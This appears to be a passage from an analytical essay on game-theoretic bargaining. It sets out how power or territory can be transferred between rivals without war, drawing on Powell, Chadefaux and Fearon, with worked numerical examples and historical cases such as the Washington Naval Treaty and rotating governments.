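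A similar problem arises when land can only be handed over in indivisible pieces. However small the pieces, B will refuse to give up even one if it cares enough about the future. A will then go to war if it prefers fighting to living with the present division, and otherwise the division will stay as it is. Suppose the territory in the first example consisted of islands worth 0.05 each. B would refuse to give up an island, since the most it will concede at once is 0.02, and A would not think an island worth fighting for. Even if A had won a draw for all the islands, it would get none of them.

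### How large a step can be

Powell gives a more general condition for when a shift in power leads to war. War follows if the shift in one period is worth more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting. If side 1 is the one growing stronger, the condition is

*δM*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *W* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

*M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are what each side can expect from fighting at time *t*, and *W* is the value of everything they have to divide, now and in the future. Side 1 cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could win by fighting. So the most it can offer side 2 is everything available today, plus whatever is left in the future after side 1 takes what its new strength lets it demand. If side 2 can expect more than that from fighting now, it fights.

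When both sides are very patient and war destroys a fraction *d* of the value, the condition becomes

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in side 1's chance of winning. If *d* is 0.2, war follows when Δ is more than 0.25. A stake that adds 0.4 to the receiver's chance is over this limit, since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. In two equal steps, each shift is worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is below 0.2. If war destroyed only a tenth of the value, the rivals would need four steps, and if it destroyed 30%, one would be enough.

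Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, later questioned whether shifts this large are common, because a side that is falling behind can usually spend more on arms. That doubt is fair for ordinary politics, but a draw for power is meant to cause a large shift. When each side in the earlier escrow example deposited 0.6 of its forces, delivery raised the draw winner's chance of winning a fight from 0.5 to 0.8.

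Staying under the limit at every step does not guarantee peace. Suppose two sides must divide something worth 100, a war would destroy a fifth of it, and each side starts with an equal chance of winning. Each can then expect 40 from war. After the first step, the receiver has a 0.7 chance of winning and can insist on 56, which leaves up to 44 for the giver. After the second, the receiver has a 0.9 chance and can insist on 72, which leaves at most 28. A giver who expects the second step to follow soon after the first will therefore fight before the first step. Krainin (2015) similarly found that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive wars, sometimes after a delay.

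The steps have to be far apart as well as small. If both sides value each year's benefits at 95% of the previous year's, the second step must come just over three and a half years after the start, and the giver must keep all the benefits until then. This timetable is hard to guarantee. After the first step, the giver can expect only 24 from fighting but up to 28 from accepting an early second step, so it can no longer credibly threaten war if the receiver wants to hurry.

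It also matters who dictates the terms. The giver has 44 left after the first step only if it gets everything the two sides save by avoiding war. If the receiver gets those savings instead, the giver is left with its expected payoff from a war at its new odds, 0.3 × 80 = 24, so it would rather fight at the start. Powell shows that in such cases a sudden jump of any size can lead to war if the sides are patient enough. A winner who wants the transfer to continue peacefully should therefore let the loser have the better terms in each bargain.

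### Giving up other power in return

Powell's condition takes the shift in power as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side doesn't reduce the shift. A state that is about to become stronger can scrap ships or withdraw troops from a border to weaken itself enough to reassure the other side. In Chadefaux's basic model, two states bargain over a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war, and they always avoid war, however large or fast the expected shift.

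Suppose A has won a draw for a province that would raise its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.9. If A scraps enough weapons to lower that chance to 0.7 as it takes over, B can get up to 44 by complying but only 40 by fighting. The whole province can then change hands at once. This is roughly the opposite of escrow, since the winner ends up with a smaller advantage instead of a decisive one.

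States have made bargains of this kind. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it agreed to limits and scrapped existing ships and others still under construction. Chadefaux also cites the partition of Poland in 1772. Russian victories over Turkey had alarmed Austria, which received a share of Polish territory as compensation. Such a bargain can preserve the balance between two rivals while harming a third party, in this case Poland.

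Chadefaux suspects that such bargains are more common than they look, because states often hold back quietly when they expect others to object. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a peaceful period with no visible negotiations can also count as evidence for it. The model also assumes that an accepted offer takes effect immediately and in full. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw 10 km from the German border, and General Joffre later reversed the order.

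The bargain works best when the winner wants the stake for something other than power. A king can take a throne and accept a smaller army, but a winner who wanted the army itself gains little by scrapping it. When the same thing is both the benefit and the source of power, Chadefaux finds that war can occur if the two sides are not equally patient. The declining side wants a large share now to protect its future position, and a rising side that cares mostly about the present won't give up that much.

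Some capabilities, such as training, morale and knowledge, are also hard to give up. Chadefaux considers this less serious than it seems, because a side with better soldiers can compensate by giving up more weapons. That is reasonable if weapons take years to replace, but less so if the side's skills let it rebuild them quickly. Other capabilities cannot be handed over in small enough steps. A country with one nuclear weapon can only keep it or give it up, and either choice may leave one side too weak.

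A state that disarms to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against its other neighbours. If B disarms to reassure C, B may lose more to A than it would lose by fighting C. The potential loss grows with each additional neighbour. Leaders may also be unable to persuade their own people to accept an agreement, or to bind their successors to it. A gunman shot Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, in 1930, after his government had accepted further naval limits. Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

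### Where a schedule breaks down

The rivals for a throne can hand over the troops, the treasury and the provincial governors one after another, but the kingship itself passes all at once. If people are loyal to whoever is king, most of the power may pass with the title, whatever the parties transferred beforehand.

After the last step, the giver has no leverage over the receiver. This isn't a problem in Fearon's model, where B's only reward for conceding is the use of the land it still has. But a winner who has everything can stop paying a deposed ruler's pension, so any compensation has to be secured before the last step, as it would be in an escrow.

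A loser who sets the pace of a transfer could also cause trouble at the end by keeping a remnant. Similarly, Fearon shows that the side making the demands can never be completely eliminated, because at some point what it has left is too small to be worth a war. This risk limits how far the winner can safely let the loser dictate terms, especially if the remnant is the disputed palace or holy place.

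Growth can also upset a schedule. Suppose *d* is 0.2 and each step adds 0.2 to the receiver's chance of winning, which is under the limit of 0.25. If the receiver's own economy adds another 0.1 between steps, the total is 0.3 and the giver will fight. The rivals could reduce each step to 0.1. But if growth alone added more than 0.25 in one period, the giver would have reason to fight even if it handed over nothing, so no schedule would help. Slowing the growth would take an agreement of the kind Chadefaux describes.

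### Taking turns

Rivals who cannot divide a throne can take turns holding it, but whoever holds it may refuse to leave. Suppose again that holding it permanently is worth 100, that war destroys a fifth of that value, and that each year counts for 95% as much as the one before. If being in office gives the incumbent a 0.6 chance of winning a war, refusing to leave is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48.

If each turn lasts one year, an incumbent that steps down returns a year later and can expect 48.7 from the arrangement, so it leaves. If each turn lasts five years, it can expect only 43.6, so it stays and fights. Short turns are therefore safer, but no country could easily change its government every year. If holding office raised the incumbent's chance of winning the fight to 0.7, refusing to leave would be worth 56, and it would refuse however long the turns were.

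This suggests dividing everything that can be divided and taking turns only with the rest. Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives did this from 1958 to 1974, alternating the presidency every four years and splitting the cabinet and Congress equally, so no president controlled the whole state. Israel's two largest parties rotated the office of prime minister in the 1980s. Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz agreed to do the same in 2020, but their government collapsed before Gantz's turn.

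Fearon thought alternating control of territory was implausible and would be inefficient for states that dislike risk. Powell makes the same point about any division that varies over time, since such states would prefer a steady half to everything one year and nothing the next. But this argument assumes the parties could share what they would otherwise alternate. If they can't, the alternative is a single draw that leaves one of them with nothing forever.

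The rivals could also draw lots each year to decide who holds power the next year. This is slightly less stable than alternating, because an incumbent that loses the draw doesn't know when it will return to power. In the example, it can expect 47.5 from leaving, just under the 48 it could expect from fighting.

### Many small draws

A series of small draws can also replace one large draw without changing the odds. Suppose A and B have five equal brigades each and both claim a throne. They toss a fair coin repeatedly, and each time the loser gives the winner one brigade. Whoever ends up with all ten takes the throne. Each side starts with an even chance, as it would in a single toss, and the process takes 25 tosses on average. If A had started with six brigades and B with four, A's chance of winning would be 0.6.

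If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the brigades and fighting costs 20, as in the earlier escrow example, neither side has a reason to fight when brigades change hands one at a time. Handing over one brigade lowers a side's chance of the throne by 0.1, which is worth 10, less than the cost of fighting. With a single toss, the loser would fight because it would otherwise give up an even chance of the throne, worth 50. So in this example, small draws make the result enforceable without a holder, a bond or an outside guarantor.

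The example depends heavily on how much a war destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the throne's value and nothing else, a side with four brigades can expect 32 from fighting and only 30 from handing one over. It will comply only if each handover takes no more than a fifth of its remaining forces. The handovers would then have to keep shrinking, and the loser would never hand over all its forces.

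Smaller steps are also needed when the stronger side wins more reliably. If *m* is 2 in the contest function, a side that has seven of the ten brigades and loses a toss can expect 60 from complying and about 64 from fighting. Steps of half a brigade would be just small enough to make complying the better choice, but the process would then take 100 tosses on average.

Each toss also requires soldiers to change sides, and a brigade that secretly stays loyal to its old commander would invalidate the calculation. Computing chips in a shared data centre would be easier to transfer, but whoever ran the data centre would again be an escrow holder.
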